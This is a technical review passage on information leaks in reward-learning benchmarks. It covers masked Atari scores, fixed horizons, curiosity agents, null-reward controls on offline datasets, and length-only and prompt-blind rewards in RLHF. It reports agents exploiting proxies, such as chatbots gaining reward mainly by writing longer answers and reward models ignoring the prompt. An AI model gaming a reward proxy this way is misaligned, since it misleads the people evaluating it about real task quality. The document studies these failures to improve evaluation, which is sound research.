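An Atari screen usually shows the player's score. A reward model trained on comparisons could learn to read the score and ignore the rest of the game, which would make it useless for a task without a score. To prevent this, Christiano and colleagues covered the score with a black rectangle in all seven Atari games they used. They also covered the number of remaining enemy ships in BeamRider and the speedometer in the racing game Enduro.

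The seals suite contains a similar tool for some of its Atari games. According to HumanCompatibleAI's *Releases* page, version 0.2 added score masking to seven Atari environments. The project's description, *Suite of Environments for Algorithms that Learn Specifications*, warns that most of its Atari environments still show the score, which is a side channel.

A null reward control would not detect this leak. Training on a zero reward does not teach an agent to raise the counter, so the null score stays low whether or not the counter is visible. The leak affects only methods that learn from human data, and researchers can measure it by covering the counter and retraining.

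A narrow range of starting states causes a similar problem. If every episode starts in almost the same way, an agent can succeed by repeating what the expert did. According to the Farama Foundation, all four numbers in CartPole's initial state lie between −0.05 and 0.05, so the pole starts within 3 degrees of upright.

Gavenski and Rodrigues (2025), in *Quantifying Generalisation in Imitation Learning*, showed that an agent can score well on such tasks by copying recorded expert actions. They recorded one expert episode of MountainCar with a score of −106.45 and replayed the same actions in 100 new episodes, without using the state. The replays averaged −104.87, above the −110 at which the task counts as solved. On Hopper, they found the recorded state closest to the robot's current one and copied the expert's action from it. This scored 3,530, compared with 3,536 for the expert.

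Both tricks depend on demonstrations, so a null reward control would miss them too. A replayed episode is a better control here. If it matches the learned agent's score, the benchmark can't distinguish a method that has inferred the goal from one that has memorised a routine.

Toyer, Shah and colleagues (2020) addressed both episode endings and starting states in *The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation*. In MAGICAL, a small robot pushes coloured blocks around a flat workspace. The team gave every episode of a task the same length to avoid revealing the goal. All demonstrations start from one arrangement of the blocks, and the tests use others. The score is 0 for a robot that does nothing and 1 for a perfect demonstrator.

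In the original arrangement, GAIL averaged 0.72 and behavioural cloning 0.64. When Toyer and colleagues shifted the robot and blocks by up to 5% of the possible range, the scores fell to 0.69 and 0.56. When they placed everything at random, the scores fell to 0.22 and 0.14. The small drop in the first test makes it unlikely that the methods earned their original scores just by replaying actions, but they had clearly not learned the goal in a form that worked when the arrangement was random.

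### Games in which curiosity leads to progress

The design of a game can guide an agent even when it has no visible endings and no score. Burda and colleagues trained agents in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, without using the true reward. The agents' only reward was curiosity, measured as the error of a network that tried to predict what would happen next:

$$r_t = \lVert f(x_t, a_t) - \phi(x_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

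Here $x_t$ is the current screen, $a_t$ is the action, and $\phi$ is a network that condenses the next screen into a list of numbers. The network $f$ predicts those numbers and improves with training, so familiar events produce less reward than new ones. The reward depends systematically on what the agent does, so it is not strictly null, but it contains no information from people about the task.

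The curiosity reward is a squared prediction error, which can't be negative, so in a game with visible endings it would also reward survival. Burda and colleagues therefore hid the endings from the agents. This made a move that loses the game worth $r + \gamma V(s_0)$ instead of only its immediate reward $r$, where $V(s_0)$ is the value of starting again. The agents still learned to avoid dying, because dying returned them to the start of the game, which they had seen many times and could predict well.

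In one version, $\phi$ learned to represent the parts of the screen that the agent's actions could change. Curious agents using this version earned more true reward than a random agent in 75% of the Atari games, and stayed ahead for most of training in about 71%. Beating a random agent is easy, but in some games the curious agents scored about as well as agents trained on the true reward. In Super Mario Bros., a curious agent discovered 11 levels and defeated bosses.

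Burda and colleagues suggest that this happens because game designers lead players from easy situations to harder and more varied ones, so an agent that looks for novelty also makes progress. In Breakout, for example, breaking bricks scores points and creates patterns the agent has not seen before.

Seeking novelty does not always raise the score. The curious agents did badly in Atlantis and Ice Hockey, and in Pong they stopped improving their scores but kept lengthening the rallies. When Burda and colleagues let curious agents control both sides in Pong, the rallies grew so long that they broke the game's emulator. Christiano and colleagues had earlier seen endless rallies from a preference-trained agent whose comparisons all came from the start of training. It had learned to avoid losing points but not to win them. Long rallies in Pong are weak evidence that an agent has learned from human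 preferences, because agents trained without human data also produce them.

An agent can also earn curiosity rewards without making any progress on the task. Burda and colleagues put a television in a maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. The agent could never predict the next picture, so it kept earning curiosity rewards from the television. It took much longer to learn the route to the goal, even though in this experiment it also received a reward for getting there.

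These results matter most for reward learning methods that include an exploration bonus. Freire and colleagues added one to preference learning, and it improved results on a task that requires ten correct choices in a row. Some of the improvement may have come from the bonus alone. To test this, researchers could set the learned reward to zero, keep the bonus and train again. On a task designed to favor exploration, this null score could be much higher than the score of an agent with no reward at all.

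### What fixed horizons cost

Endings are common in reinforcement learning partly because they save time. According to the imitation library's documentation, they cut out situations where the outcome is already settled, so more of the agent's experience comes from moments when its actions matter. If an untrained agent drops the pole in CartPole after 20 steps and the episode stays frozen until step 500, 96% of the data shows a fallen pole. Restarting immediately avoids this waste, but only in tasks where a restart doesn't cancel the benefit of success.

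Fixing the episode length also creates difficulties. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes two cases. If the limit is part of the task, the agent needs to know how much time is left, because the best action may depend on it. If the limit is only there to make training convenient, the algorithm should estimate the value of continuing past the cut-off instead of treating the cut-off as a real ending. A benchmark that handles time limits wrongly may make a good reward look bad.

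Some tasks don't have a natural fixed length. In a 2022 AI Stack Exchange thread, *why could there be information leak if we do not use fixed horizons*, a user objected that their environment could finish well before any imposed limit. The reply recommended the tools in seals, which can fill the remaining steps if the task has a maximum length. This solves the programming problem, but it changes the task being tested. Fixing the length also changes scores. The expert on the fixed-length Hopper in imitation's benchmark earns about 204, while Orsini and colleagues list 2,798 for the standard version, so raw scores from the two versions can't be compared.

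These drawbacks are usually acceptable when comparing reward learning methods, because slower training affects all the methods, while information leaked through episode endings favours those whose bias happens to suit the task.

### Partial adoption in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies have only partly adopted these safeguards. Chirra and colleagues fixed episode lengths in their robot tasks but not in their games, and Scherer and colleagues kept the simulator's success signal.

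Gavenski and Rodrigues focused on starting states. Their 2025 benchmark, Labyrinth, generates mazes and ensures that no training layout appears in the tests. In 5 by 5 mazes, GAIL reached the goal in 61% of the training layouts and 3% of the test layouts, and behavioural cloning did so in 37% and 2%. Part of the difficulty came from the network and the length of training, since behavioural cloning reached the goal in 100% of training layouts and 53% of test layouts with a larger network and ten times as much training.

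Labyrinth still ends an episode when the agent reaches the goal. In one variant, stepping on an ice tile also ends it. A method biased towards short episodes could therefore gain an advantage in the training layouts, and training an agent on a constant reward of −1 would measure that advantage. GAIL scored only 3% on new layouts, so such a bias can have added very little there, but checking for it will become more important as methods improve.

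## Offline benchmarks re-run with zero, constant and random rewards

A null reward control is easy to run in offline reinforcement learning. Researchers keep the recorded states and actions, overwrite the reward at each step, and train as before.

In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) ran this check on D4RL, a popular collection of offline datasets. To test their method for learning a reward from comparisons of recorded clips, they wanted tasks where a high score would be evidence of a good learned reward. On each of 17 tasks, they trained agents with the true reward, a reward of zero, and a constant reward equal to the dataset's average, and averaged the scores over three random seeds. They tried four offline algorithms and published the comparison for one, advantage-weighted regression (AWR).

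Many D4RL tasks have several datasets, named after the skill of the agent that produced them. "Random" data come from an agent that acts at random, "medium" data from a partly trained agent, and "expert" data from a fully trained one. "Medium-replay" data contain everything an agent did while training to the medium level, and "medium-expert" data mix medium and expert data.

| Task and dataset | True reward | Average reward | Zero reward | "Random" | Published degradation |
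|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah-medium | 4096.0 | 3984.4 | 3898.3 | −285.8 | 2.5% |
| HalfCheetah-expert | 467.8 | 511.1 | 493.1 | −285.8 | 0.0% |
| HalfCheetah-random | 11.0 | −49.4 | −48.3 | −285.8 | 20.0% |
| Hopper-medium | 1152.1 | 1192.8 | 963.6 | 18.3 | 0.0% |
| Maze2D-umaze | 104.4 | 56.5 | 55.0 | 49.5 | 87.3% |
| Flow-merge-random | 160.3 | 85.2 | 85.6 | 117.0 | 57.7% |
| Kitchen-mixed | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 16.7% |

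On HalfCheetah-medium, the agent trained on zero reward earned 95% of the score of the agent trained on the true reward. On six of the 17 tasks, the agent trained on the constant average reward outscored the one trained on the true reward. On Maze2D, by contrast, both null rewards led to scores only slightly above those in the "Random" column. The task is to roll a ball to a fixed target, but in the recordings the ball travels between randomly chosen places, so an agent that copies them moves around competently without heading for the target.

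### Why AWR on a zero reward is behavioural cloning

AWR first estimates $V(s)$, the average return that followed each state in the recordings. It then trains the policy to copy the recorded actions, with more weight on actions that led to a better return than average:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\log \pi(a \mid s)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{R_{s,a}-V(s)}{\beta}\right)\right]$$

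Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset, $R_{s,a}$ is the recorded return after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the weights favour good actions. If every reward is zero, $R_{s,a}$ and $V(s)$ are also zero, so every weight is $e^0 = 1$ and the objective reduces to $\mathbb{E}[\log \pi(a \mid s)]$, which is behavioural cloning.

A constant reward has the same effect if all the recordings that pass through a state continue for the same number of steps. If they don't, their remaining lengths affect the weights. Suppose two recordings pass through the same state, one ending 10 steps later and the other 30, and every step earns 0.1. Without discounting, their returns are 1 and 3, and the average is 2. With $\beta = 1$, the weights are $e^{-1} = 0.37$ and $e^{1} = 2.72$, so the policy copies the longer recording about seven times as strongly. A constant reward of −0.1 would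 reverse the weights, and the policy would favor the shorter recording.

The published scores fit this explanation. On Hopper, episodes end early when the robot falls, and the average reward is positive. Training with the average reward scored higher than training with zero reward on all five Hopper datasets. On HalfCheetah, where every episode lasts 1,000 steps, it scored higher on three datasets and lower on two.

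Shin and colleagues conclude that a trivial reward often gives expert performance when the data come from an expert, but their own scores support this only weakly. On HalfCheetah-expert, the agent trained on the true reward scored 468, about a ninth of what AWR achieved with medium data, so the null rewards only matched a run that had gone badly. Li and colleagues provide better evidence, having obtained near-expert scores on the same dataset with true, zero, random and negated rewards.

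### The degradation percentage

To decide which tasks to keep, Shin and colleagues calculated how far performance drops without the true reward. Let $T$ be the score with the true reward, $A$ the score with the average reward, $Z$ the score with zero reward and $P$ the number in the "Random" column:

$$\text{degradation} = \frac{\max\big(T-\max(A,Z,P),\,0\big)}{T-\min(A,Z,P)} \times 100\%$$

For HalfCheetah-medium, this is 111.6 divided by 4381.8, or 2.5%. The team set a threshold of 20% and kept five tasks: two mazes, the Flow-merge traffic simulation, HalfCheetah-random and Kitchen-complete, in which a robot arm handles kitchen objects.

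The "Random" column almost certainly shows the score of a policy that acts at random, not of an agent trained on random rewards. The column has one value for all five HalfCheetah datasets and another for all five Hopper datasets, whereas training on different datasets would have given different scores. The Hopper value of 18.3 also matches the 18 that Orsini and colleagues list for a random policy.

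Including a random policy makes the denominator larger and the percentage smaller whenever that policy does worse than the null rewards. *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (Shin, Brown and Dragan, 2021), an earlier version of the work, reported the same scores but divided the drop by the size of $T$ alone. This gave HalfCheetah-random a degradation of 539%, compared with 20.0% in the later version. Neither percentage describes the result well. The robot made almost no progress under either reward, scoring 11 with the true reward and −48 with the better null, while AWR reached about 4,000 on the same task with other data.

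The random policy can also affect the numerator. On Flow-merge it scored 117, well above both null rewards, so the formula uses the true reward's lead over the random policy (43 points) instead of its lead over the better null reward (75 points).

Two of the published degradation figures for Kitchen don't match the formula. On Kitchen-complete, the true reward and the zero reward both score 0.3, which implies zero degradation, but the published figure is 25%. Rounding could explain this, since scores of 0.33 and 0.25 would give about 25%. Rounding can't explain the figure for Kitchen-mixed, which is 16.7% but should be zero because the average reward scored 0.5 and the true reward scored 0.3.

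### Re-scoring a preference learning method

The method Shin and colleagues tested on these tasks trains several reward networks on comparisons of recorded clips. In its best version, each new comparison uses the pair of clips on which the networks disagree most. The method then labels the whole dataset with the learned reward and trains the policy with AWR. In most experiments, a program answered the comparisons instead of a person.

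Shin and colleagues scaled the results so that a random policy scores 0 and an agent trained on the true reward scores 100. On this scale the method scored 93.5 on Maze2D-umaze and 103.0 on HalfCheetah-medium, so it appears to succeed on both. They did not calculate null-adjusted shares, which set zero at the null score, but readers can calculate them from the published figures.

| | Maze2D-umaze | HalfCheetah-medium |
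|---|---|---|
| Published score (random policy = 0, true reward = 100) | 93.5 | 103.0 |
| Learned score in the task's own units | 100.8 | 4,227 |
| Better null score | 56.5 | 3,984 |
| True-reward score | 104.4 | 4,096 |
| Null-adjusted share | 0.93 | 2.2 |

The share of 0.93 on the maze is good evidence that the method learned most of what could be learned from the true reward. The share of 2.2 on HalfCheetah-medium is meaningless, because the true reward scored only 112 points above the better null reward, and the two null scores differed by 86. If each score had a standard error of 50 points, the standard error of the share would be about 1.2. Another version of the method, which measured uncertainty by randomly switching off parts of a single network, scored 94.4 on the published scale, but its share is −1.2, and in the task's own units it scored below both null rewards.

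The maze result also held with human judges. In a pilot study, six people answered comparisons for a larger maze, Maze2D-medium. The method scored 122.6, compared with 134.6 for the true reward and 34.5 for the better null, a share of 0.88.

One pair of new tasks designed by Shin and colleagues provides strong evidence of learning without a null run. They recorded 1,000 episodes of random behaviour in a version of CartPole where every episode lasts 200 steps and the pole can swing all the way round. They then used preferences over this dataset to train one agent to spin the pole clockwise and another to spin it anticlockwise, which the agents did for an average of 128 and 190 steps per episode respectively. The pole can't turn both ways at once, so a policy that ignored the preferences could score at most 200 on the two tasks combined, but these agents scored 319. As with Freire and colleagues'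 two EarlyTerm tasks, the same behaviour can't succeed at both.

### Agents that outperform their recordings without a useful reward

Imitation explains how an agent can match its dataset without a reward, but not how it can do much better, as Li and colleagues found in many cases. They trained about 16,000 agents with five offline algorithms, using 15 D4RL datasets and 15 robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark. The wrong rewards were zero, random and negated. The scores below are for ATAC, an algorithm that judges each policy by a deliberately pessimistic estimate of its value. They are averaged over ten seeds, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100.

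| Dataset | Recordings | Behavioural cloning | True | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper-medium | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper-medium-replay | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| HalfCheetah-medium | 40.7 | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| HalfCheetah-medium-expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
| HalfCheetah-expert | 88.1 | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

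On Hopper-medium, agents trained on each of the three wrong rewards scored higher than those trained on the true reward, and about twice as high as the recordings. The robot in the recordings stayed up for an average of 457 steps, while these agents almost always lasted the full 1,000. Agents trained on the negated reward learned to stay up and move forward even though that reward penalised both.

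Li and colleagues attribute this to the combination of pessimism and the kind of data in the datasets. Pessimism makes the agent avoid situations the dataset doesn't cover, a tendency they call the survival instinct. In many datasets, the behaviour that can continue longest without leaving the data is also good behaviour.

Their illustration is a grid world with a key worth +1 and lava worth −1. The recordings stop when the agent touches lava, and otherwise continue until time runs out. The key is an absorbing state, so an agent that reaches it can stay there indefinitely. The offline algorithm works backwards from the end of the episode:

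1. It starts by assuming the lowest possible value everywhere.
2. It raises the value of a move only as far as the data justify, and subtracts a penalty proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of times the move appears in the dataset. A move seen 100 times has a tenth of the penalty of a move seen once.
3. After the agent touches lava there are no further recordings, so the assumed low value remains and spreads back to the moves that lead there.
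4. Around the key the recordings continue, so the moves that lead to it keep a higher value.

The algorithm found the same route to the key with zero, random and negated rewards. Behavioural cloning failed because it copied each recorded action regardless of where it led, including the actions of agents about to touch the lava.

### Survival as a constraint

Li and colleagues proved that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves a constrained optimisation problem, although nobody wrote the constraint into it. Let $\tilde r$ be the reward in the dataset, right or wrong, and let $c(s,a)$ be 1 if the dataset never contains action $a$ in state $s$, and 0 otherwise. The problem is

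$$\max_\pi V^\pi_{\tilde r} \quad \text{subject to} \quad V^\pi_{c} \le 0$$

where $V^\pi_{\tilde r}$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ under the reward $\tilde r$, and $V^\pi_c$ is the expected discounted number of steps that the policy spends outside the data. In words, the agent earns as much of the given reward as it can without ever leaving the data.

The constraint arises because the data contain no rewards for unrecorded steps. Many reward functions therefore match every recorded step but differ elsewhere, and a pessimistic algorithm has to do reasonably well under all of them, including those that give unrecorded steps very low rewards. Suppose recorded rewards are never below −1, but an unrecorded step might have a reward of −2. At $\gamma = 0.99$, staying within the data at the worst recorded reward gives a return of −100, while leaving it for good might give −200. The agent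 therefore stays within the data, even if every recorded reward is −1.

A zero reward leaves only the constraint to stay within the data, so every policy that satisfies it is equally good. A random reward between 0 and 1 has a similar effect on average. A negated reward makes the agent look for the worst policy that stays within the data. On Hopper-medium, even that policy scored 91.5, because the main way to do badly was to fall over, and falling takes the robot outside the data.

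A dataset has a positive data bias if every policy that solves the constrained problem also does well under the true reward. Li and colleagues define the bias as $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest amount by which a solution can fall short of the best possible true return, across a set of possible wrong rewards. If an optimal policy recorded the data, a policy can stay within the data only by acting optimally, so $\varepsilon$ is zero and the bias is infinite. An expert that occasionally makes bad moves can remove this bias, because a policy can then make those moves and still stay within the data. Behavioural cloning would still work well on such data, since it would make the bad moves only as often as the expert did.

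In many offline datasets, longer recordings have higher returns, a pattern called length bias. It occurs in most of the Hopper and Walker2d datasets because episodes end when the robot falls. An agent trained online with a constant reward can learn to avoid falling only if that reward is positive, whereas pessimistic offline training favours long survival even when every recorded reward is negative.

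The theorem assumes that the dataset covers what the best policy would do, and it does not account for the practical difficulty of finding a policy that survives.

### Datasets where wrong rewards fail

All HalfCheetah recordings last 1,000 steps, so their length carries no information. On HalfCheetah-medium, ATAC with a wrong reward did about as well as behavioural cloning and worse than with the true reward. Li and colleagues attribute this to the survival instinct, which keeps the agent close to the data. These data have no positive bias, so the agent needs a good reward to do better than imitation. The dataset is still a problem for testing reward learning. The zero-reward agent earned 84% of the true-reward score, so even a poor learned reward could look fairly good.

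The reward mattered more when the data was varied. The Hopper-medium-replay dataset contains the behaviour of many different policies, so a learned policy can stay within the data in several ways. ATAC scored 101.5 with the true reward and 77.2 with the best null reward. PSPI, another pessimistic algorithm, scored 101.4 with the true reward, 46.9 with random rewards and 32.4 with zero rewards. On HalfCheetah-medium-expert, which includes very good and very poor trajectories of equal length, the true reward doubled ATAC's score. These datasets are much better tests of a learned reward than Hopper-medium.

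The null score also depends on the algorithm. The Decision Transformer, which predicts the next action from a target return and doesn't maximise return, scored between 75 and 77 on Walker2d-medium with all four rewards. A researcher who used it on this dataset to compare learned rewards would find almost no difference between a perfect reward and a misleading one.

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) scored 81.4 on Walker2d-medium with the true reward and 2.0 with zero reward, but the drop came from a change to the dataset, not from the reward. For the runs with wrong rewards, Li and colleagues edited the Hopper and Walker2d datasets to delete the steps on which the robot fell. When they deleted those steps and kept the true reward, CQL scored 2.1. In the same check, ATAC scored 86.8 before the deletion and 86.4 after it, so its results are more trustworthy.

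The team deleted the falls because an ending in the dataset acts as an absorbing state. A fallen robot would count as staying within the data, and the survival instinct would no longer favour keeping upright. In Meta-World, they marked success as an ending so that staying in the finished state would count as safe. Without this marker, every Meta-World episode would last 500 steps, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that such data generally have no positive bias. Both choices follow from the theory, but they require knowing which endings are good, so the data preparation supplied some of the information that the wrong rewards lacked.

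The Meta-World results were mixed even with that help. Each dataset had 10 recordings of a scripted controller and 100 of the same controller with random noise added. ATAC inserted a peg into a hole in 82% of attempts with the true reward, 88% with zero reward and 92% with the negated reward, compared with 58% for behavioural cloning. It opened a drawer in 72% of attempts with the true reward and 35% with zero reward, while behavioural cloning succeeded in 88%.

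### The worst wrong reward and the best null

Li and colleagues suggest estimating a dataset's positive bias from the scores of agents trained on wrong rewards. If $\hat J^*$ is an estimate of the best possible score, the formula is

$$\text{estimated bias} = \frac{\hat J^*}{\max\big(\hat J^* - \min(J_{\text{zero}}, J_{\text{random}}, J_{\text{negated}}),\,0\big)}$$

In an invented dataset, the best possible score is 100, and agents score 90 with zero reward, 85 with random rewards and 60 with the negated reward. The lowest score is 60, so the estimated bias is 100/(100 − 60), or 2.5. If agents had scored 95 with the negated reward, the lowest score would be 85 and the estimate would rise to 6.7. If all three scores had been 100 or more, the estimate would be infinite.

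Shin and colleagues would judge the same dataset by its best null. Suppose training on the true reward also scores 100, the average reward scores 88 and a random policy scores 0. The best null is then the zero reward, at 90, so the degradation is 10% and the dataset fails their 20% threshold. Its bias is only 2.5 by the other measure, which might suggest that the reward matters a good deal.

The formula based on the worst score is useful to someone who wants to train a robot with an unreliable reward and needs to know how bad the outcome could be. For testing reward learning, the right comparison is the best null score, which shows how well an agent can do with no information about the task. That comparison should exclude the negated reward because it isn't null. A low estimated bias is therefore not enough to show that a dataset is a good test of reward learning.

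### Choosing datasets for preference learning

In *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024) used wrong rewards to check a benchmark before comparing methods on it. They rejected D4RL because of the earlier findings, although most papers on offline preference learning had used it. They created new datasets from Meta-World and the DeepMind Control Suite, another set of simulated robots. Most came from the training history of agents that had reached a success rate of around 50%. The team then trained agents on true, zero, random and negated rewards with implicit Q-learning (IQL), one of the five algorithms in Li and colleagues' experiments.

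The null scores were low. In the box-closing task, agents trained with the true reward succeeded in 93.4% of attempts, and agents trained with each wrong reward succeeded in less than 1%. The null score was highest relative to the true-reward score on sweep-into, where the robot sweeps an object into a hole. Agents succeeded there in 78.8% of attempts when trained with the true reward and 24.7% when trained with zero reward.

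These null scores change what the main results mean. The table covers three methods, each of which used 500 comparisons: a standard reward model, Shin and colleagues' method, and Choi and colleagues' own method, LiRE, which places clips in ranked lists instead of comparing separate pairs.

| Task | Best null | Standard reward model | Shin and colleagues' method | LiRE | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
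| Button press from above | 13.0% | 9.6% | 12.1% | 67.2% | 88.3% |
| Sweep-into | 24.7% | 24.8% | 25.9% | 49.1% | 78.8% |
| Drawer-open | 25.7% | 98.1% | 94.1% | 99.4% | 100.0% |

On sweep-into, the standard model and Shin and colleagues' method did no better than an agent trained on zero reward. Without the null scores, a success rate of 25% on this task would look like partial learning. But both methods had clearly learned drawer-open. LiRE's null-adjusted share on sweep-into is 0.45, so it gained a little under half of what the true reward could add.

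Choi and colleagues screened the datasets with only one algorithm, IQL, and one group of settings. Li and colleagues found that ATAC and PSPI often did better than IQL on wrong rewards. Low null scores with IQL are enough for comparing methods that all train their policies with IQL, but a researcher who used the same datasets with a more pessimistic algorithm would need to measure the null scores again.

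### When insensitivity to the reward is useful

A dataset that makes the reward irrelevant is a poor test of reward learning, but it may be useful for training a robot. Li and colleagues describe offline reinforcement learning as "doubly robust", because it can succeed if either the reward is correct or the data have a positive bias. Where a good reward is hard to write, engineers could accept an imperfect one and collect data that leave the agent few ways to behave badly. This goes against the usual advice to collect data as varied as possible. Varied data make a better policy possible when the reward is correct, but they also give the agent more ways to follow an incorrect reward.

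An agent that stays within safe recordings should behave safely. Li and colleagues tested this on 16 datasets in which simulated vehicles and other robots can incur costs for unsafe behaviour. They deleted every step with a cost and ran ATAC on the rest, giving it no information about safety. It kept the total cost within the limit on nine datasets. The best specialised algorithms for each dataset, which had access to the costs, did so on seven. On the four tasks that involve driving in circles, ATAC's costs were about three to six times the limit.

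The D4RL and Meta-World scores may overstate how well someone without the true reward would do. For each dataset and each reward, Li and colleagues tried up to four levels of pessimism and chose the one with the best score under the true reward. They then trained new agents for the published results. This avoids reporting lucky tuning runs, but the setting was still chosen using the true reward. That choice can affect the results, and it can be unreliable. With random rewards on Hopper-medium-expert, PSPI scored 101 in the two tuning runs and averaged 59 in the ten that followed.

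The same robustness makes harmful patterns in the data hard to correct. Li and colleagues warn that an agent may reproduce racial or gender bias in its training data, and that relabelling the data with a different reward can't easily remove it. If the data favour behaviour that the user doesn't want, even training on the correct reward may not prevent it.

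## Preference-trained language models compared with length-only and prompt-blind rewards

Developers also train chatbots on fixed collections of human comparisons. The reward model usually scores each answer once, at the end, so a constant reward gives long and short answers the same return, and episode endings don't reveal which behavior is wanted. The risk comes instead from superficial features of the text, such as length and formatting, that tend to accompany the answers people prefer.

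The usual procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers fit a Bradley-Terry reward model to comparisons between answers to the same prompt, then train the chatbot, for example with PPO, to maximise

$$R(x,y) - \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}})$$

where $R(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The second term is a penalty that grows as the chatbot's policy $\pi$ moves away from the starting model, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Finally, a judge, often another language model, compares the trained chatbot's answers with a rival's. The share of comparisons the chatbot wins is its win rate, which takes the place of the true reward because no formula defines a helpful answer.

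### A reward for length alone

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, replaced the reward model with a formula that depends only on the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the answer:

$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

$L$ is a target length. With a target of 156 tokens, an answer of 156 tokens gets a reward of 1, and answers of 100 or 212 tokens get 0.64.

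The team used three datasets. WebGPT contains human judgements of answers to general questions. In Stack, the preferred answer to a technical question is the one with more upvotes. In RLCD, a language model wrote both replies, one under instructions to be unhelpful. For each dataset, the team started with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model that could already follow instructions, and trained one copy with an ordinary reward model and another with the length formula. A simulated panel of judges, built from OpenAI models, compared each copy's answers with the starting model's on 500 prompts. The table gives win rates, with average answer lengths in tokens in brackets.

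| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% (100) | 50% (203) | 50% (59) |
| Learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| Length-only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Length-only reward, no penalty for drifting | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight answers from the starting model | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The length-only reward produced 75% of the learned reward's gain on WebGPT and slightly over 100% on the other two datasets. These shares are rough, because a win rate based on 500 prompts has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. But the learned reward did not clearly beat the length-only reward on any of the three datasets.

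Extra length doesn't fully explain the result. On WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest of eight answers produced longer text than training on the length-only reward, but won fewer comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for drifting keeps the model from padding its answers with repetition, so it adds description instead. Win rates on those two datasets were low without the penalty, which fits this explanation. Training with random rewards and the same penalty would show whether some of the gain comes from PPO itself.

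The team also examined how the ordinary reward model's scores rose during training. They grouped answers into bands of 20 tokens and measured the improvement within each band. On WebGPT, improvement within bands accounted for only 2% of the total rise, and the rest came from a shift to longer answers. The within-band share was 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The WebGPT estimate is less reliable than it looks, because answers from before and after training rarely fell into the same band. It rose to 15% when a stronger penalty for drifting from the original model kept the lengths closer together.

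### How close length comes to a null reward

A length-only reward isn't strictly null. People preferred the longer answer in 55.7% of WebGPT comparisons, and the longer answer was also the preferred one in 59.6% of Stack pairs and 63.1% of RLCD pairs. Singhal and colleagues also chose target lengths that made answers longer but not too long. But the reward ignores content, so a false answer of the right length gets the full reward, as does an answer to a different question. It resembles a constant +1 in CartPole, which also reflects one crude fact about the task. Beating a random reward would show that the chatbot learned something from the comparisons, but that could just be to write longer answers. To show that it learned more than that, it would have to beat the length-only reward.

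One objection is that length can be a legitimate part of what people want. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that longer answers may be more informative, and *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* notes that people usually prefer detailed, comprehensive answers, which need more words. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of spoken dialogue systems, human judges had a length bias of 12.9% and language-model judges one of 17.3%. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, accounts for this by subtracting the human preference for longer answers from the judge's. By that measure, the language-model judges in *MTalk-Bench* would have a bias of 4.4 percentage points.

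If the objection is right, the chatbots trained on length may really have improved. But that wouldn't show that the reward model had learned to judge answers, since a developer could have written "aim for 156 tokens" without collecting any comparisons.

But a reward model can learn more than length from the comparisons. Singhal and colleagues removed pairs from the Stack data until the longer and shorter answers were preferred equally often. A chatbot trained with the new reward model wrote shorter answers than the starting model (148 tokens against 203) and won 57% of comparisons with the ordinary RLHF chatbot. The same method failed on RLCD, where the new chatbot won only 44%. In a separate test on harmlessness, the learned reward slightly favoured shorter answers, perhaps because refusals are short and usually harmless.

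### Scorers that see only part of the text

Testing a reward model takes less compute if no chatbot has to be trained. Researchers take new pairs of answers in which one is known to be better and count how often the model scores it higher. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) counts a tie as half a success, so a model that gives every answer the same score gets 50%. Always picking the longer answer gives a higher baseline. Singhal and colleagues' reward models beat this length baseline on all three datasets, by 6 points on WebGPT (61.5% accuracy), 10 on Stack (70%) and 17 on RLCD (80%).

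Yet chatbots trained on these reward models did no better than those trained on length alone, possibly because a chatbot optimises the reward on its own answers, which may differ from the test pairs. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) gives this as a reason benchmark accuracy can mislead. Among eight answers to the same WebGPT prompt, the correlation between length and reward was 0.72, so writing more was an easy way to raise the reward.

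A prompt-blind scorer receives the answer but not the question. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* that the usual training objective also allows a reward model to ignore the prompt. Each pair of answers typically appears with only one prompt, so a model can learn which answer won from the answers alone. When the researchers gave a strong reward model the wrong prompts, the gaps between its scores for the two answers stayed centred on their original values.

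They then built a dataset on which a reward model would do worse if it ignored the prompt. For half of the original comparisons, they added a copy with the preference reversed and an instruction that justified the reversal, either to answer as briefly as possible or to answer at as much length as possible. A small reward model trained on this mixture averaged 46.4% on RewardBench, a standard test, compared with 52.0% for one trained on the original data alone. The model trained on the mixture had learned to prefer the originally rejected answers in general, rather than only when an instruction called for them.

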